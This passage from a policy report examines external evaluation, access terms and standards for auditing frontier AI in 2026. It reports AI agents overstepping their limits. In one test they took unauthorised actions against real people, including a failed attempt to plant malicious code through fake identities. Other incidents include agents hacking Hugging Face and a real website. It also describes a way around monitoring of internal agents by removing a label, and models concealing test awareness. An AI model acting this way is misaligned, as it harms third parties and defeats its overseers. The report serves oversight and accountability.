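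OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, the same day METR and Redwood published their 91-page assessment, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Agreement between the two does not amount to two separate confirmations, because OpenAI acknowledges in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment informed its own analysis. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

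### Government testers

Governments also test AI models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks how models perform on hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, from novice to expert. It also tracks skills a model would need to act without human control, such as copying itself to other computers, which is tested in simplified form. Developers trust the institute enough to let it test models with some safety filters switched off, which the public cannot do.

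The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed in 2025. CAISI tests unreleased American models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It can examine models with downloadable weights without an agreement, as it did with DeepSeek's models in 2025.

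On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created another route for testing, allowing the federal government to examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before their public release. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports that participation is voluntary and that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) leads the process of deciding which models qualify. The White House stressed that it was not overseeing all new models and presented the order as a way to protect critical infrastructure from AI-assisted hacking.

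Anthropic, Google and OpenAI welcomed the order. Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute liked that it was voluntary but objected that it was vague about which models qualify and which "trusted partners" get early access. He feared that the NSA director's discretion would let the government punish companies it was in dispute with, such as Anthropic, which was then fighting the administration over a Pentagon contract. Because participation is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result can also decline to take part.

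Thirty days may be enough to measure a model's hacking skills, but would have been too short for METR's work at Anthropic, which took eleven weeks, or for its review of a single section of the February risk report, which took more than seven.

### When the test itself causes an incident

In July 2026 AISI learned that a test can endanger people who are not part of it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine comparison of two simulated computer networks in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge. The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities.

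In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a Mythos agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

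Mythos misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These rates are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, because the conditions were unusual and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used.

AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within its limits. Nobody had told the agents not to target real people, and the institute had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, and a general security alert revealed it on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI now plans to justify internet access case by case, monitor tests live and check that each task has a legitimate solution.

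Better instructions might not have kept the agents within their limits, since AISI found that they also overstepped in some runs where their instructions were sufficient to solve the challenge legitimately. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's first response, which called for a broader discussion of how to evaluate such agents safely. AISI also planned an independent review by METR, which lists AISI among its funders.

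Private testers have made similar mistakes. Anthropic found four incidents in cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

Attackers can also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave it access to public models and used it heavily, and that in May it saw others probing its systems. METR believes neither group reached sensitive information. A developer should therefore check an evaluator's security before sharing an unreleased model or a private risk report, and an evaluator that tests models' hacking skills needs containment as strong as the developer's own.

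## What outside evaluators are allowed to see

A developer that invites outsiders to examine a model also decides which parts they see, how long they have and what they can publish. These decisions limit the claims an evaluator can check. Someone who can only type questions into a chatbot may get a dangerous answer, but can't find out whether the developer already knew about it. Deeper access to frontier models still depends mostly on private contracts, although European and Illinois law give a few outsiders a right to it.

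### Six levels of access

The levels run from what any customer can buy to what very few outsiders have ever had.

| What the evaluator can examine | A claim this can check | A claim this cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | A health chatbot sends people with stroke symptoms to the emergency department | The underlying model could not help to make a weapon if the filters failed |
| The model without safeguards | The model scores below human experts on virology questions even when it does not refuse | The public product's filters stop determined attackers |
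| Reasoning traces | The model wrote down no plan to cheat in the runs the evaluator read | The model had no such plan |
| Weights and internals | The safeguards survive a stated amount of further training | The developer never rewarded the model for cheating |
| Training records | The developer kept a test's questions out of the training data | Staff act on the warning signs that appear in training |
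| Staff and governance documents | The safety committee saw a bad result before it approved a release | The model will behave well in situations that nobody has tried |

More access at one level doesn't always make up for a gap at another. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a proposal from the research centre GovAI, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they could read records of the agents' actions and reasoning but could not query the model involved. They could therefore study what the agents had done, but could not test whether the same model would have done it under clearer instructions.

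For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the finished model, a "railfree" version without safeguards, and the raw chains of thought. Chains of thought help evaluators only if the model writes its thoughts down. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned being tested 2% of the time at first and more than 20% of the time later in training. They also warn that a model may learn to keep thoughts about being tested out of its text, in which case evaluators could see the problem only in versions earlier than the released one.

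### What has changed since 2024

In January 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued against relying on queries alone in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which inputs are most likely to make the model fail instead of guessing, study its internal activity, and train it further to bring out hidden abilities. The paper also called for access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, which help an auditor decide where to look.

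That argument still holds, but it came before developers gave AI agents so much work inside their own companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company monitors every agent.

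In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Changing a single setting removed the label and let the agent work unmonitored. Because of a separate bug, the helpers that an agent calls on for parts of a task also went unmonitored. METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Querying the model or inspecting its weights would not have revealed the flaw, because it was in the software around the model.

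### Terms that shape a finding

Even with excellent access, an evaluator who has too little time may find nothing. A fixed visit is easy to plan, but it may end just as the evaluator finds something interesting. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, which is normal in some dangerous industries. The US nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two inspectors at every plant. Continuous access lets evaluators follow changes and check whether repairs work, but it ties up scarce experts, and people who share an office for years may become reluctant to criticise one another. The proposal addresses this reluctance by having colleagues outside the company review the findings periodically.

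A developer that decides when to invite a review can choose a time when it expects a good result. Inspectors of drug factories and restaurants often arrive unannounced for this reason. A surprise visit to an AI company would be harder to arrange, since staff have to vet the visitors and set up their access.

A report that finds no problems covers only the questions within the evaluation's scope. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September 2026. A developer knows its systems well enough to suggest useful questions, but it may overlook or avoid others. Charnock and colleagues therefore argue that the developer should give evaluators anything more they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it should have to explain that reason to the evaluators.

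Publication terms vary most. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers can take it into account. In the four-company pilot, METR needed approval only to disclose non-public information. Some contracts let the developer withdraw and block publication of the findings. Announcing only that a review took place can then mislead readers, who may take participation as a sign that the company did well.

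Redaction is reasonable when it protects a password or a training method. Before reading the conclusions of an outside report, a buyer should check whether the developer can also remove a finding because it is embarrassing, and whether the evaluator can tell readers how much the missing material matters.

### The embedded assessments and the pledges before them

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised much deeper access through embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside the company. Charnock and colleagues report that Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting a review team with "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessment staff. Sam Altman followed on 12 September, pledging that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed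 general support.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developer, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will search the company's largest reinforcement learning run for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

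Goodfire's role differs from the others because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likens this role to contract work. Goodfire's work could count as a first-party check under ISO's definitions if OpenAI controls it.

Apollo and Transluce have published many of their terms, which the table compares with Anthropic's pledge.

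| | Anthropic's pledge | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Permissions comparable to those of internal risk assessment teams | At first, selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and some researchers | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning; selected alignment tests and safety case documents |
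| Publication | Anthropic can redact sensitive or confidential information, but not findings because they are unfavourable | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | One report, covering released models only; OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. But it may not publish results about internal-only models, which are the results outsiders are least likely to learn any other way.

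Evaluators' access to staff is also limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seem really allowed to talk to employees. None can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

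Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, described their access as deep and focused on the tools that matter most for the safety claims under review. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

The programme clearly falls short of Altman's pledge, but it goes well beyond OpenAI's earlier practice. By OpenAI's own account, its earlier external testing centred on early versions of models before release. Under the programme, METR can, for instance, set its own priorities within the training run and sample the model at several stages. Anthropic's pledge is more generous on paper, but it should not get credit for access that nobody has used yet. In METR's later study of how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research,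 which was separate from the three-week test in March, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale researchers warned the limits may keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. But Apollo kept the right to explain its working conditions publicly, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement. An inconclusive report that explains what was missing would be more useful than a reassuring report that leaves this out.

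### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 made the question of who can talk to evaluators more sensitive. On 9 October, the company confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, the week before. The three had published a letter to OpenAI's leadership the day before that confirmation. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes the company as saying that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

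The dismissed researchers reject OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company had described the problem as the manner of communicating with METR, and added that talking to METR was the job. The letter expressed fear that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

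Both accounts could be partly true, since a person whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share. Outsiders would need to see the investigation's findings and the messages to judge. Whichever account is more accurate, anyone at OpenAI who considers telling an assessor about a problem now knows that the company may treat a mistake in handling information as grounds for dismissal. The November list of approved employees restricts assessors, but it may also reassure the people on it, because they have clear permission to talk.

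### Researchers without a contract

Most people who test AI systems have no agreement with the developer. Ramaswamy and colleagues could examine ChatGPT Health on their own because they asked it ordinary medical questions. But a researcher testing whether a disguised prompt could extract overdose instructions would have to defeat a safeguard, which developers' terms of service typically forbid.

The usual penalty is losing an account, which can end a study halfway through. A developer could also sue for breach of contract. In the United States, researchers have to consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and copyright law, which bans circumventing technical protections. Lawsuits against good-faith AI researchers are rare, but a university's lawyers may advise against a project because of the uncertainty alone.

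Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules, and under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend their accounts. Because attackers could claim to be researchers, the protections come with conditions, such as avoiding harm to users and reporting flaws responsibly. Brundage and colleagues likewise want to protect only those who follow established good practice.

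Signatories to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet conditions on matters such as user data and public safety. But the promise binds only the company that makes it. When agents in the UK AI Security Institute's test tried to put malicious code into a real project, no assurance from an AI developer could have stopped the project's maintainer from suing or a prosecutor from bringing charges.

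Companies also offer bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting certain flaws privately. According to Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, OpenAI now offers nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws. Such programmes developed around computer security, where a typical flaw exposes other customers' data and an engineer can confirm it in an afternoon. Poor advice about asthma from an AI model is harder to handle this way, because it may appear in one answer out of ten and the company may not accept that it is a flaw.

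*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws. Researchers would fill in a standard form that describes the flaw and how to reproduce it. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept reports of other flaws as well as security bugs, and that protect the people who report them. A coordinating body would pass each report to everyone it concerns, because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on its competitors' models, and a vendor that builds on a model may never hear about a flaw its supplier already knows of. Researchers would normally give companies time to fix a flaw before publishing it, which protects users as long as the delay has an end date. Giving companies this time is also one of OpenAI's principles for its assessors.

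### Who has a legal right to look

The public authority with the broadest right of access to frontier models is the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Article 92 of the AI Act allows it to evaluate a model if a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access. The right of access may not cover models that a developer keeps for internal use.

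The EU's Code of Practice also requires its signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to a summary by AVERI, an auditing research institute, reported in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This helps the evaluators a developer selects, but outsiders cannot use it to demand access.

Illinois will go further when its yearly audits begin in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly has given the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer published with redactions. What counts as necessary depends on the audit's purpose, which is to check whether the developer has met the act's requirements, including following its own safety framework. If the developer promises nothing in its framework about how it rewards models in training, an auditor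 may struggle to show that training records are necessary.

Nobody else has a comparable right to examine a frontier model. California and New York require large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but don't require them to give any evaluator access. An academic, a journalist or an agency whose server was hacked by an AI agent must rely on the developer's goodwill or a court order. A hospital has more leverage before it signs a contract, when it can insist on access to logs, notice of model changes and permission to test.

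### Trade secrets, security and on-site review

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. Training methods can be worth billions of dollars, and an evaluator may learn them by overhearing a conversation. Every outside organisation with access to an unreleased model gives attackers another target. Outside tests can also cause harm. OpenAI describes a hacking exercise involving its models and the testing firm Irregular in which the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and a model broke into the real site.

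Legal risk also deters companies from cooperating with outside evaluators. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. An AI company might reasonably fear having to hand over an evaluator's notes in the same way. Charnock and colleagues observe that while assessments remain voluntary, only the companies that cooperate face this risk.

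On-site review addresses many of these concerns. Evaluators work on the company's premises and devices, see only what the assessment requires, and leave without copies. In patent cases, opposing experts already inspect source code on secured computers in a lawyer's office, with a log of every visit. US law bars some senior bank examiners for one year from taking paid work with a bank they supervised, and a similar rule could stop an evaluator from carrying secrets to a competitor. With strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

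Some checks require the developer to reveal even less. An evaluator can write tests for the developer to run on its unfinished models, or examine a random sample of training tasks. These methods are cheaper and safer, but the evaluator has to trust that the developer ran the tests properly or drew the sample fairly.

The Illinois act lets developers require on-site review and restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. These restrictions protect secrets, but together they can make an audit hard to carry out. An auditor who can't keep notes may be unable to support a disputed finding months later.

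On-site review also doesn't inform the public if the developer redacts the evidence afterwards. Transluce's agreement partly addresses this by sending the full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can see whether a redaction protects a secret or hides unfavourable findings. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but it still belongs to the organisation under review.

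## Choosing the standard to test against

An audit shows whether a company met a particular standard, so even a careful audit with full access to the model reveals little if the standard is weak or covers the wrong thing. AI standards come in four main kinds: limits on a measured result, such as an error rate; required processes; lists of technical controls; and safety frameworks that developers write for themselves.

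### Four ways to check one claim

An auditor cannot check a developer's claim that its new model is safe to release, because the claim doesn't specify the use, the users or the acceptable level of risk. Each kind of standard replaces it with a narrower claim that an auditor can check.

| Kind of standard | What the auditor might check | What a pass would prove | Why the model could still be unsafe |
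|---|---|---|---|
| Measured result | The model gives dangerous medical advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations | That version stayed below the limit in those tests | Real conversations differ, or the danger is of another kind |
| Required process | A committee reviewed the risks before release | The committee met and followed the procedure | The committee misjudged the risks |
| Technical controls | Filters, logs and a shutdown control exist and work | The listed controls worked when the auditor tried them | The list leaves out a control that matters |
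| Developer's own framework | The developer applied the thresholds and safeguards it had published | The developer kept its promises | The developer promised too little |

A measured result comes closest to what a buyer wants to know, but whether a model passes can depend on the details of the standard. If a model fails in 2 of 5,000 test conversations, its observed failure rate is 0.4 in 1,000, well below the limit in the table. But the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 1.3 in 1,000, so it would not pass if the standard applied the limit to that bound. The standard also has to specify the answer format and define a failure, since both affected the error rate in the triage re-test by Fraile Navarro and colleagues.

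A process standard can deal with faults that don't exist yet. If it requires the developer to retest after every update, those tests may catch an error that appears months after the audit.

Lists of controls are easy to check, but a company can satisfy them with controls that can be bypassed. Anthropic, for example, could truthfully have reported that it monitored its internal AI agents before a METR researcher found a way around the monitoring. Testing against a standard would reveal such a gap only if the standard required someone to attack the control.

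The result of an audit against a developer's own framework depends on what the developer wrote in it. GPT-6 Astra's virology score of 55.8% exceeded the threshold OpenAI had set. A developer that had set its threshold at 60% could have treated the same score as reassuring and still passed the audit.

### The main documents in December 2026

| Document | Kind | Status | What a company can show |
|---|---|---|---|
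| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process | Published in 2023 | A certificate for its management system |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Process | 2023 version in use; revision under way | Its own statement that it follows the framework |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Process, built around the developer's framework | Published in July 2025; voluntary | Its signature, and documents for the EU's AI Office |
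| AIUC-1 | Technical controls, with repeated tests | In use; available with an accountants' examination | A certificate for a named product |
| EN 18286 | Process | Published in July 2026; legal effect since October | That it meets the AI Act's rule on quality management |

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set objectives for its use of AI, assess the risks, choose controls and review how well they work. The organisation can omit a listed control if it justifies the omission, so two certified companies may have quite different safeguards.

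The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not also satisfy the AI Act's rule on quality management. It told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that the two differ fundamentally in their purpose and in how they define risk. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which may include a company's commercial objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. ISO/IEC 42001 does require companies to consider effects on people, but a certificate is not evidence that a company complies with the Act.

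The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a framework that divides AI risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers responsibilities and policies, "map" identifies the risks of a particular use, "measure" assesses them, and "manage" decides what to do about them. The framework is guidance and has no certification scheme, so a vendor that calls itself "NIST-aligned" has usually judged this itself. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a revision is in progress. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. A contract that relies on the framework should therefore name the version.

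AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It comes closer to testing the product than ISO/IEC 42001 does. When the audit software firm Fieldguide (2026) announced its certificate, it described thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents and tests of the agent's behaviour at least every quarter. KPMG (2026) reported more than 900 technical tests of its own certified product, aIQ Capture, including attempts to make it invent facts or obey malicious instructions. The certificate covers none of KPMG's other AI tools. As with any red-teaming, readers cannot tell from the number of tests how often the product fails.

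In 2026 AIUC and the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, announced a joint offering. It combines AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accounting firm reports on a service company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the combination promising because it joins established auditing practice to technical tests of agents. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells such assessments. The AICPA's criteria are also changing, and KPMG expects the next version to cover AI.

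Schellman describes AIUC as a provider of certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. AIUC also approves the auditors who apply its standard, an unusual number of roles for one company. Selling insurance may encourage rigour, since an insurer loses money when the agents it covers cause damage. But AIUC also needs companies to want its certificate.

### What the EU Code requires of outside evaluators

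Two of the EU Code of Practice's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission describes the third, on safety and security, as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, according to the chairs' statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer that declines to sign can show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

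Signatories must have independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), this requirement does not apply if the developer has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or could not find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must have relevant expertise and follow strict rules on security and confidentiality. The developer must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.

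This goes further than the disclosure that California and New York require. But the exception for a failed search could become a loophole, because few organisations can test the most capable models and a developer can make the job unattractive. The AI Office would need to check how hard the developer had looked and what terms it had offered.

### How a European standard acquires legal force

The AI Act states only in broad terms what high-risk systems must achieve, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. Two private organisations write them, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. Their members are national standards bodies. A standard acquires legal force in six steps:

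1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards that cover particular requirements of the law.
2. Experts in a joint committee, JTC 21, draft the text by consensus. Commission officials attend and advise, but they do not draft or vote.
3. The draft goes to a public enquiry, in which national members and other interested parties can comment. A formal vote normally follows.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. Companies can use it, but it has no special legal effect yet.
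5. The Commission assesses the standard. It checks, for example, that the wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices and that other testers could reproduce the tests.
6. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the authorities must presume that a provider who meets the standard complies with the requirements it covers. Lawyers call this a "presumption of conformity".

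The presumption shifts the burden of argument. A provider that does not follow the standard must show by other means that it complies. If a provider has followed the standard, an authority that suspects a breach must produce evidence of one. A national government or the European Parliament can also object to the standard itself, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

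The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. EN 18286, the only standard cited for the Act so far, is about quality management. A company selling a hiring tool can use the standard to show that it has proper procedures for designing the tool, documenting it and correcting faults. Following the standard creates no presumption that the tool is accurate or that its training data are suitable.

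The Code of Practice does not reach the sixth step. The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but the European Parliament's timeline notes that only harmonised standards create the presumption of conformity. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any standards on general-purpose models.

### Three years to the first standard

The Commission made its first request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. They approved EN 18286 in June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication the following month. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

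CEN and CENELEC sent out *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard on one of the Act's central requirements, for enquiry in May 2026. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published standards and reports from their joint committee and 35 under development. The published total overstates progress because it includes documents such as a standard on the skills of AI ethicists.

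Several things slowed the work. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, notes that the first request came well before the Act was adopted, so the experts began without a final law. They also had to reach consensus among many interested parties. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together. The committee also could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management, because it was unsuitable.

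In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed that they can publish a draft standard without a formal vote if the public enquiry on it is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. The drawback is that comments from the enquiry wait for the next version. A critic could identify a flaw in time to correct it, and the flawed text could still gain legal force unless the Commission refused to cite it.

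The missing standards helped push the Act's high-risk duties back to December 2027 at the earliest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the 2026 amendments were mostly cosmetic and only delayed the demands on high-risk systems, which she considers excessive, without fixing them. People exposed to those systems will also wait longer for protection.

The extra time may still be too short. EN 18286 took about a year from the start of enquiry to citation. At that pace, the Commission could cite the risk management standard in mid-2027, about six months before the first duties apply. A standard whose draft enters enquiry in early 2027 would arrive too late for companies to prepare. In February 2026 the Commission was not planning to write common specifications as a substitute, though it was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

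### Whether an unsafe product can pass

A poor tool can pass a process standard, because orderly procedures do not guarantee a good tool. BSI, Britain's national standards body, replies that EN 18286 is meant to work alongside other standards on topics such as risk, data and accuracy. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards favours requirements on the product's design and properties over those on the company's competence or resources.

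The reply correctly describes the complete set of standards. In December 2026, however, only the quality management standard has legal effect, so the reply relies on standards that companies cannot yet use. Until the others arrive, a buyer can ask the vendor for the missing part, a measured result on cases like the buyer's own. The hospital could require the vendor to report how often the tool under-triages asthma patients, and agree on the limit before seeing the result.

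### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that large technology companies dominate the drafting and favour light requirements, while civil society groups lack money and people. The campaign group counted 143 members of the joint committee and classed 55% as representing companies or consultancies, 16% as academics and 9% as civil society.

The Commission responded with a different count. In a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. "Independents" is a loose category, and the committee's membership list doesn't give professional affiliations, so outsiders cannot easily tell which count is more accurate.

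Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. A large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for years, which few charities can do. But an association of small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and trade unions lead the group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits it with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, including on AI.

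The Commission also argues that industry's central role is reasonable because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. That justifies including companies, but it doesn't explain why the public should not know whom each expert works for. The Commission holds that standards become part of EU law only when they are cited, so the public has no overriding right to see the minutes and working papers behind them. Interested parties can still comment on the draft during the public enquiry.

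The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the record published with the European Commission's 2026 reply. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she still wanted the process to be more open. Campaigners made a similar complaint about the Code of Practice. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025) reported that they accused consultancies of having conflicts of interest when hired to support the Code's drafting.

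### Frameworks that promise too little

If an auditor only checks whether a developer followed its own framework, a cautious developer with demanding promises can fail while a careless one with vague promises passes. The audit may even discourage developers from making ambitious promises, since the auditor could find that they broke any specific commitment they make. This matters most under the American state laws, which give large developers considerable freedom over what their frameworks promise.

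The Code of Practice answers part of this objection by setting a minimum. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, lists four risks that need particular attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must describe how each systemic risk they identify could cause real-world harm, and then analyse that risk. They cannot leave manipulation out of the framework just because it is hard to measure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also treats the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that could influence developers elsewhere.

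The Code still lets each developer decide how much risk to accept, and it binds only companies that sign. An auditor can reduce the problem by giving two opinions, one on whether the developer kept its promises and another on whether those promises were adequate. The second requires more judgement and is easier to dispute, but without it the 60% virology threshold would go unchallenged.

### Tests that go out of date

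Fixed tests become less useful as models learn the answers or the questions become too easy for them, as happened with most of Anthropic's tests for automated research. Standards change much more slowly. The EU first requested AI standards in 2023, before companies gave AI agents much of their internal work.

Standard-setters have responded in different ways to the pace at which developers release models. AIUC requires quarterly tests. NIST calls its framework a "living document", though the 2023 version is still the current one. CEN and CENELEC plan to start on the next version of a fast-tracked standard as soon as they publish the current one. Only the quarterly tests come close to matching the pace of model releases.

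If the tests change every quarter, however, products certified in March and September may have passed different tests, and a buyer cannot compare them from the certificates alone. One solution is to keep the requirement stable and update only the tests. For example, a standard can require that a tool send at least 99% of emergency cases to emergency care, while the assessor regularly replaces the test cases and keeps the new ones secret. The buyer's contract should record the version of the product, the version of the tests and the changes that would require retesting.

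## What New York City's compulsory bias audits achieved

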